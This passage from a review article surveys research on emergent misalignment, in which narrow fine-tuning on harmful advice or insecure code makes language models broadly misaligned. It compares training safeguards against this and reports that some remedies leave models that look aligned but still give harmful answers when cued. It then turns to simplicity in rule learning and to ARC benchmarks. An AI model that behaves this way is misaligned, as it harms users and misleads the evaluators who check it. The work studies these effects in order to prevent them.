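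In the team's early experiments, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60 per cent of medical questions and about 40 per cent of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects did not limit the bad answers to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. With one bad example to every twelve good ones, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

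A penalty on changed behaviour elsewhere did work. The researchers trained the model to minimise

$$\text{loss on the bad medical answers} + \lambda \times \text{KL divergence from the original model on other subjects}.$$

The KL divergence, the measure used in the PAC-Bayes bounds, here compares the two models' probabilities for each next word. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model could therefore represent the narrow rule, but ordinary training did not lead to it.

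The team then compared the narrow and general solutions in three setups, from a single added vector of 5,120 numbers to a larger set of added weights. They made two main comparisons:

- To measure efficiency, they scaled each solution's added weights up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss, and typically did so with smaller weights.
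- To measure stability, they replaced the added weights x with $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$, where y is random noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, 80 per cent of x remains. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three setups.

When the team removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models drifted back to the general solution.

The general solution fits the medical data better, which is odd because both rules give the same medical answers. One possible reason is that the narrow rule has to check whether a question is medical, and the usual loss is very high when that check fails. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 90 per cent, for an average loss of 0.11. The narrow model gives it 95 per cent when it recognises a medical question and 1 per cent when it doesn't. If the narrow model misses one medical question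 in 20, its average loss is 0.28, and it does worse than the general model once it misses more than about 1.2 per cent. This is only a conjecture, and language models are usually good at recognising medical questions.

Soligo and colleagues also report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the effect of such fine-tuning. This is a reason for caution about explanations that make the effect sound obvious in hindsight. The same caution applies to efficiency and stability, because the team measured them after learning which solution training tended to produce. In a talk on the work, they acknowledged that these measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they had not tested whether the measures predict how models generalise.

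### Predicting where the rule will spread

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of the spread in a model before fine-tuning. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it read each test question, and used them to predict how harmful its answers would be after fine-tuning. The predictions accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in harmfulness between questions.

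This shows that a model's earlier training partly determines which questions the new rule will affect. The result is less useful for predicting those effects before fine-tuning, because the researchers had to fit their formula to the fine-tuned model's answers to other questions. They also used only two closely related models in this part of the study.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning rate schedule during training on risky financial advice could lead to a narrower rule. They looked for runs that both fitted the data better and stayed better aligned than another run. The largest alignment advantage they found was about 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but only about 4 points on sets of at least 200 questions. Runs that fitted the financial data more closely were generally more misaligned elsewhere. They tried only a limited range of schedules,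 but the results agree with Soligo's finding that the narrow solution is hard to reach without a direct penalty.

A rule learned from narrow examples may spread to cases people don't expect. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from one combination at a time and tested it on all twelve. The harmful behaviour spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. For instance, training on harmful medical tutoring is more likely to affect tutoring in finance than summaries of medical texts.

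### A simpler rule or a familiar one?

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the wider rule is simpler. This explains fairly well why bad medical advice generalizes to bad advice of all kinds, since the model only has to drop the condition "in medicine". It works less well for insecure code, because dropping the condition from "write insecure code when someone asks for code" doesn't produce a rule about Nazis. The model needs a more abstract rule that covers both, such as "act like someone who wants to do harm", and that rule is short only if the model already has a compact way to represent such a character.

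A second explanation is that the model learns that representation during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a vast amount of text. Stories, news and arguments on the internet often describe people who behave badly in several ways at once. Fine-tuning would then only have to strengthen the representation. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful data ended up with nearly the same internal direction for misalignment, and that this direction affected predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow direction did.

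Nadaf tested the idea more directly on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before harmful fine-tuning, he had the model read the same answers under two sets of instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and the four sets overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random ones left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

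This is good evidence that the wide rule uses something already in the model before fine-tuning. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the model may have lost the ability to imitate any bad adviser. Nadaf took the directions from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so he could not show that pretraining created them. The study has one author and tested one model.

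*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a third account, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This may be part of the cause, since Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even the most highly rated chemistry answers produced some broad misalignment, though less than the worst-rated ones did. But Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a model with no safety training, so erosion cannot be the whole explanation.

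Simplicity and pretraining are compatible explanations. Pretraining gives a model something like a language of its own, in which a familiar rule can be short, as "nold books stay" was in the library's catalogue. On present evidence, this combined explanation seems more plausible than a preference for simplicity that is independent of pretraining.

### Safeguards during training

If the examples don't show where a rule should stop, a developer can add that information during training. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, a paper in the proceedings of the 2026 ICML conference, compared five ways of doing so:

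- A KL penalty discourages changes in the model's answers.
- A feature penalty, LDIFS, discourages changes in its activations.
- Persona steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less need to learn it. The developer removes the direction afterwards.
- Inoculation prompting does something similar with words, by telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant.
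- Interleaving mixes ordinary good answers into the data, here 5 per cent extra. In a selected version, the researchers chose answers that an aligned model found much more likely than misaligned models did, and left out refusals.

They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on harmful code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. The first two columns of numbers below are averages over these four data sets. The "narrow task" column shows how often the model gave the harmful answers it was trained to give, which measures whether it still learned the intended task. The last three columns give accuracy on harmless tasks: algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, questions in Faroese, and mathematics, which a smaller model learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. All figures are percentages.

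| Safeguard | Misaligned elsewhere | Narrow task | Swapped operators | Faroese | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Feature penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 29.4 | 39.5 | not tested |
| Persona steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 34.9 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
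| Interleaving, selected | 1.0 | 36.3 | 36.1 | 40.3 | not tested |

The KL penalty prevented the model from learning the swapped operators at all. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training examples themselves, so it also limited the change that the training was meant to produce. Soligo's penalty applied only to other subjects, so it did not interfere with the medical task. Persona steering almost eliminated the spread but ruined the reinforcement learning, leaving the model well below the 66.3 per cent it had scored before training.

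Selected interleaving has the best overall results, though it is the researchers' own method and most of the scores come from single runs. Its main drawback in these tests was that the model gave incoherent answers more often than with the KL penalty or persona steering, though less often than with no safeguard. The success of interleaving is hard to reconcile with Soligo's failure to obtain a narrow rule by mixing in good advice. The two teams used different models, data and ways of adding weights, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters.

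A low rate of harmful answers on standard questions may also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models after common remedies, including inoculation prompts and further training on good data. The models could look aligned on ordinary questions and still give harmful answers when the questions contained cues from the original training. These remedies may restrict the broad rule to certain contexts without removing it.

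### Why developers want rules to spread

The same tendency makes fine-tuning useful. A developer who wants a polite and honest assistant can't provide an example for every request it will receive, so the model has to apply what it learned to subjects the examples never covered. It will sometimes apply a rule too widely, as children do when they say "goed" instead of "went".

Good behaviour can spread just as widely as bad. Askin and colleagues started with models that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, then trained them on good answers from one combination of subject and task. Most combinations brought the rate of misaligned answers close to zero, whichever task had caused the misalignment. A safeguard that confined every lesson to its own subject would have prevented this repair. Developers therefore need a way to specify how far each lesson should spread, rather than a general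 preference for narrow rules.

### What would settle the explanation

Domingues and colleagues observe that researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training methods, so nobody has tested the explanations against one another. The most direct test would be to pretrain otherwise identical models on texts that either link bad conduct across subjects or keep each kind separate, then fine-tune them all on the same narrow data. If models learn the wide rule because it is simpler regardless of pretraining, all of them should learn it. If they learn it because pretraining makes it available, bad conduct should spread much less in the models whose pretraining texts kept each kind separate.

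In a small experiment, Askin and colleagues pretrained a network on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, and the researchers arbitrarily labelled one "misaligned". Training the network to give that answer in one setting made it give that answer more often in others, so some spread occurs without any concept of harm. The spread from a difficult task was wider when pretraining contained more "misaligned" answers. This suggests that pretraining plays a role, but an experiment on artificial sequences can't show whether ordinary text gives large models a general concept of bad conduct.

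Harmless rules could also be used to test whether brevity or familiarity makes a rule spread. Researchers could teach a model an arbitrary habit in medical answers, such as always mentioning a colour, and compare it with a habit that suggests a familiar kind of person, such as a pompous doctor. In both cases, the rule that covers all answers is shorter because it drops the condition that the answer be medical. If brevity is enough, both habits should spread to other subjects. If familiarity matters, the pompous style should spread further and bring other traits of such a person with it. Before fine-tuning, researchers should measure the efficiency and stability of the competing rules and publish their predictions, since experts have already failed once to predict such a result.

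## Which rule people and current models infer from a few examples

Researchers can find out which rule a person or model has inferred by giving examples that fit several rules and seeing how the learner answers new cases. They can also ask the learner to state its rule.

### What people prefer

*How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, a preprint that the journal *eLife* published with its reviews, tests whether people prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Participants saw a scatter of points and chose which of two flower beds it came from. The beds were simple shapes, such as a dot or a line. When both fit equally well, the line usually has the lower marginal likelihood, because it is the more flexible model. The study splits this penalty into four components:

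- Dimensionality: the source of the scatter could be anywhere along a line, but a dot allows only one place.
- Volume: a long line contains more possible sources than a short one.
- Boundary: if the scatter lies beside the end of a line, the line continues in only one direction from there, so fewer of its points fit well.
- Robustness: depending on how a shape curves, points near the best-fitting one may fit almost as well or much worse.

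Suppose a scatter has ten points, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and a dot and a straight 10-centimetre line are equally close to the scatter's centre. The line's marginal likelihood is then about a thirteenth of the dot's. It falls to about a twenty-fifth of the dot's if the line is twice as long, or if the scatter is moved to the end of the original line.

When both shapes were equally close, people tended to choose the simpler one. All four components of simplicity had a statistically reliable effect, though volume had the weakest. In one version of the task, simplicity still affected people's choices even though the instructions told them to pick the closest shape, which makes simplicity irrelevant. Neural networks trained on the same task used the four components only when the feedback rewarded using them.

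One reviewer doubted that sensitivity to these quantities is a preference for simpler shapes, and noted that the study used only four combinations of shapes. Another thought people were unlikely to calculate such penalties in the moment. The researchers replied that people show the preference when choosing between equally close shapes, and that the volume penalty in this task depends only on the length of the line. Those choices are good evidence of a real preference, but they don't show that people would judge rules about books or numbers the same way.

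Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, studied rules more like the library's. They taught 87 people to sort eight cartoon bees into good and bad. The bees differed in three yes/no features, and using just one feature worked better than chance but could not sort every bee correctly. For example, suppose a bee is good if it has at least two of the three features. Going by a single feature then sorts six of the eight bees correctly.

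People learned the bees that fitted the simple rules faster than the exceptions, and so did small networks trained from scratch on the same task. The researchers also estimated which rule each person was using at each point and measured its complexity by its sensitivity, the average number of features that would each change the answer if reversed on its own. A one-feature rule has a sensitivity of 1, and the two-out-of-three rule has a sensitivity of 1.5. Sensitivity rose during learning for both people and networks.

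Afterwards, people sorted bees with one feature hidden. The researchers looked at 20 people who had mastered a problem where any of the three features could serve as a simple rule. The more these people had relied on a feature during learning, the more they relied on it in this test. This suggests that an early simple rule still influences people after they learn a better one. But when a bee's two visible features suggest different answers, the full rule may allow either, so some people may have used their favourite feature only to break ties.

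### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model can learn a rule from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The model predicts each token, a word or part of a word, from all the text before it. As it processes the examples, it computes activations that carry information about the rule and affect its later predictions. These activations aren't carried over to a new prompt without the examples, where the model starts again from the same weights.

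Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, argue that training a model to predict the next token rewards short descriptions. Their argument uses prequential coding, a method of compressing data by predicting each item from the earlier ones. An item takes few bits if the learner gave it a high probability, and the total for N items is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(d_i \mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1}).$$

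Suppose a learner gives equal weight to the ten library rules that use at most one feature and predicts the answers for the assistant's six books in order.

| Book | Rules that fit so far | Probability given to the right answer | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5/10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The total is 2.3 bits. A learner that gives equal weight to all 65,536 rules never does better than even odds on these six books, so it needs one bit per book, or six bits in total.

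The usual training objective for a language model is the sum of these prediction losses, so training minimises a code length. A complete description of the data must also include the learner, which could be very long if it had memorised one data set. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore consider training on many data sets. To keep the total loss low across all of them, the model must predict well after only a few examples. They conclude that the model implicitly learns to fit simple rules with low training error.

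The loss exactly equals the code length, but the conclusion about simplicity is weaker. Which rules allow a short code depends on the training data sets. If most training libraries restricted "nold" books, a model would achieve the lowest total loss by assigning high probability to rules about noldness. So the argument shows that training gives a model a prior suited to its training data, and this prior favours simple rules only as far as those data do.

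The experiments are consistent with this. Elmoznino and colleagues trained models on invented problems, including linear relationships, sums of waves and a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. Models trained to predict the next item generalised better than those trained only to reduce error on the examples. However, current methods could also underfit and fail on new kinds of task.

### Do language models give the simplest explanation?

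*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether models prefer simple explanations, using invented categories. In a typical problem, rompuses and sarpers are kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The model has to suggest statements that explain why they are rainy. The simplest answer is "Dalpists are rainy". "Rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy" also explains everything, but needs three statements.

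Sun and Saparov scored the answers in three ways. Weak accuracy requires only that the statements explain every observation, while strong accuracy requires the simplest set. The quality score is the average number of times the explanations use each of the model's statements, divided by the same average for the simplest set. In the example, "Dalpists are rainy" explains three observations, whereas each of the three statements in the longer answer explains one, so the longer answer scores 1/3. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero.

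Three people each chose the best of three explanations for 100 problems. Choosing by the quality score matched the majority's choice 79 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for choosing by length alone.

The models generally scored above 80 per cent on both kinds of accuracy when problems had one hidden statement and the simplest category trees. Accuracy fell as the trees gained levels. On problems with several hidden statements, most models dropped from above 80 per cent with one level to below 50 per cent with two, although the average number of hidden statements rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At four levels, with about 47 facts and 6.6 hidden statements, the models still explained all the observations at least 20 per cent of the time but rarely found the simplest explanation.

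The newer reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5.4, did better than an older Llama model. On small trees, often nearly all of their explanations were valid, but their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the trees grew. Models sometimes added a redundant statement about a subcategory or repeated an observation as its own explanation. Eight worked examples with trees of the same size improved strong accuracy on the larger problems.

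These results show that a model can explain all the data without giving the simplest explanation. They don't show whether it lacks a preference for simplicity or just failed to find the simplest explanation among many facts. Researchers could test this by giving the model both explanations and asking it to choose, as the human judges did. Sun and Saparov conclude that models fall short of human parsimony, but they didn't measure how well people find such explanations themselves.

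### The ARC puzzles

The best-known test of learning rules from a few examples is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. In one puzzle, every grid is three cells by three, and each row of the input has one grey cell. The position of the grey cell (left, middle or right) determines the colour of the whole row in the output.

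The puzzles were hard for computers for years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of them by searching through programs, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5 per cent. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but needs more reasoning steps. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the original puzzles.

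A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 competition, which used ARC-AGI-2, by solving 24 per cent of the puzzles. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (March 2026) reported that every system it compared lost 23 to 77 per cent of its ARC-AGI-1 score when tested on ARC-AGI-2. A system that combined several models lost the least, while single frontier models generally lost 40 to 63 per cent. Even so, the foundation regards progress on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that current models reason well.

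Part of the improvement may come from training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers have, deliberately or not, trained models on so many ARC-like tasks that the models need to adapt much less to each new one. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each digit in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This shows that the model had been trained on ARC data, but not how much that raised its score. Such training gives a model a strong prior for ARC puzzles, much as synthetic tables gave TabPFN a prior for real tables.

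ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed examples with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment and can look for evidence about which of the remaining possible rules is correct. The score for each level is the ratio of human moves to the player's moves, squared, so a player who takes twice as many moves as a person scores 25 per cent. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent.

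Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and can supply it with tools or strategies. The foundation therefore keeps two leaderboards. For the official one, every model gets the same short instructions, with no tools and no harness made for these games. The community leaderboard accepts results from such harnesses, but teams report their own scores. The foundation does not normally check these scores and warns against treating them as evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

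One reason for the warning is that a harness may help with some games and not others. In the foundation's early tests, one harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A high score does not show that a model found the rule the puzzle's designer intended. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a puzzle about coloured borders on which four of five AI agents settled on an arithmetic rule that fitted every example, although the correct rule was geometric. The fifth agent began with the same arithmetic rule, then started a new search focused on shapes and found the geometric rule.

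In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined how often models infer the intended rule from a few examples. They gave three models puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of 480 relatively easy puzzles built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and asked for both an answer and the rule behind it. They judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fitted the examples, or one that didn't fit them, and compared the results with rules that people had written in an earlier study.

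In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the least frequent colour numbers in order and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

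The table shows results for models that received the grids as numbers and could run Python code.

| Solver | Correct answers, % | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule, % |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 |
| People | 73.0 | about 7 |

The comparison between people and models is not entirely fair. People saw coloured pictures, so they could not have used a rule about colour numbers, and the researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules behind people's correct answers. Still, the models' results are good evidence that accuracy overstates how often they find the intended rule. The rules the models stated seem a reasonable guide to what they did, because those rules matched their answers in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked.

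Accuracy can also understate how often a model infers the intended rule. When the models received pictures, o3 answered only 29.2 per cent of the puzzles correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent. Gemini's figures were 5.8 and 23.5 per cent. The models often failed to identify the size of the grid, so they could infer the right rule and still produce the wrong output.

Another way to look for unintended rules is to change how a puzzle looks without changing its rule. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits that represent colours with symbols such as "?" and "&". GPT-5.2's accuracy, averaged over two runs, fell from 79 to 65 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Since the choice of digits is arbitrary, the familiar format must have helped the model somewhat. It may have used numerical shortcuts, or the symbols may just have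 made the grids harder to process.

### Does this hold for 2026 models?

Nobody in these studies has repeated the count of unintended rules on models from 2026, but two newer studies test whether such models can use a rule reliably. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and three proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Besides the ordinary task, each model had to do five things with the rule in each puzzle:

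- write a program that carries it out
- decide which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- create a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The models solved between 63 and 89 per cent of the puzzles on the ordinary task, but passed all five tests of other uses on only 21 to 58 per cent. MiniMax solved more puzzles than Kimi on the ordinary task (72.9 against 63.4 per cent) but passed all five other tests on fewer (20.6 against 38.6 per cent). On 50 new puzzles written for the study, no model passed all five tests on more than 8 per cent.

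Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that passed each of five independent tests 85 per cent of the time would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. When a model wrote a program that worked on the original ARC-AGI-1 puzzle but then gave a wrong answer on one of the other tests, that answer matched the output of the model's own program only 21 per cent of the time. Most of these mistakes therefore came from failing to use a rule that worked, rather than from consistently applying an unintended one.

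Most of the models in the study ran with low reasoning effort, and the study has no scores for people on the five uses. Some examples marked as faulty may also fit another rule consistent with the puzzle. In the grey-cell puzzle, for example, it is hard to say how far the rule should extend. One existing program for generating new examples extends it to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. When the researchers tested the models' programs on such broader versions of the puzzles, accuracy fell to about 3 per cent. They reasonably treat this as a fault in the test, because a solver who has seen only three-cell rows has little reason to expect that extension.

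Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, gave models ten test grids for each rule instead of the usual one to three. They generated 1,600 new puzzles around the ConceptARC ideas, each with three examples, and checked by hand that the examples determined the rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 per cent of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. It did best on rules about the centre of the grid (83 per cent) and worst on rules about counting (33 per cent).

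A single right answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred the whole rule. But requiring all ten answers to be right is a strict test, because a model that knew every rule and applied it correctly 95 per cent of the time would get all ten right on only 60 per cent of the puzzles. The study also tested only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so it doesn't show how well the strongest commercial models would do.

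The researchers also tested the effect of giving more examples. They trained a small network, VARC, from scratch on the three examples for each puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids on 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it did so on 58 per cent, more than any of the language models managed with three. The shortage of examples was a large part of the difficulty for a learner with little prior knowledge.

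Mondorf and colleagues also found that, in the middle and later layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have similar activations even when they looked different. This suggests that the model represents something more general than each puzzle's appearance. The researchers did not test whether changing these activations changed the answers, so they could not show that the model uses this information to solve the puzzles.

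### Separating the rule from familiar patterns

On a familiar puzzle, a model can give the right answer by inferring the rule from the examples or by recognising a pattern from its training. A test that separates the two needs puzzles whose rules are new as well as their grids. The ARC Prize Foundation used a practical measure of novelty when it designed the ARC-AGI-3 games. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs put together, the games were probably too similar. Researchers could use the same measure to compare new puzzles with public ones, and then build pairs of familiar and unfamiliar rules of about the same length. They could run the test as follows:

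1. Show each rule in several forms, such as digits, symbols and pictures, and give people the same forms.
2. Ask the solver to write down the rule before it sees any test cases. Models could write it as a program.
3. Choose about ten test cases on which the intended rule and its main rivals give different answers.
4. Compare the answers with both the intended rule and the one the solver wrote down.

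A model that depends on familiar patterns should do worse on the unfamiliar rules or forms, even when those rules are not longer than the familiar ones. If the model has inferred an unintended rule, its answers should match the program it wrote but differ from the intended answers. If it has found the intended rule but makes mistakes applying it, the program should be correct and its answers should differ from the program's output.

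The human results matter for interpreting the second of these outcomes, because a designer's intention does not by itself make one of the rules that fit the examples correct. If most people infer the intended rule and a model does not, the model lacks some expectation that people share. If people also disagree about the rule, the puzzle probably needs another example.
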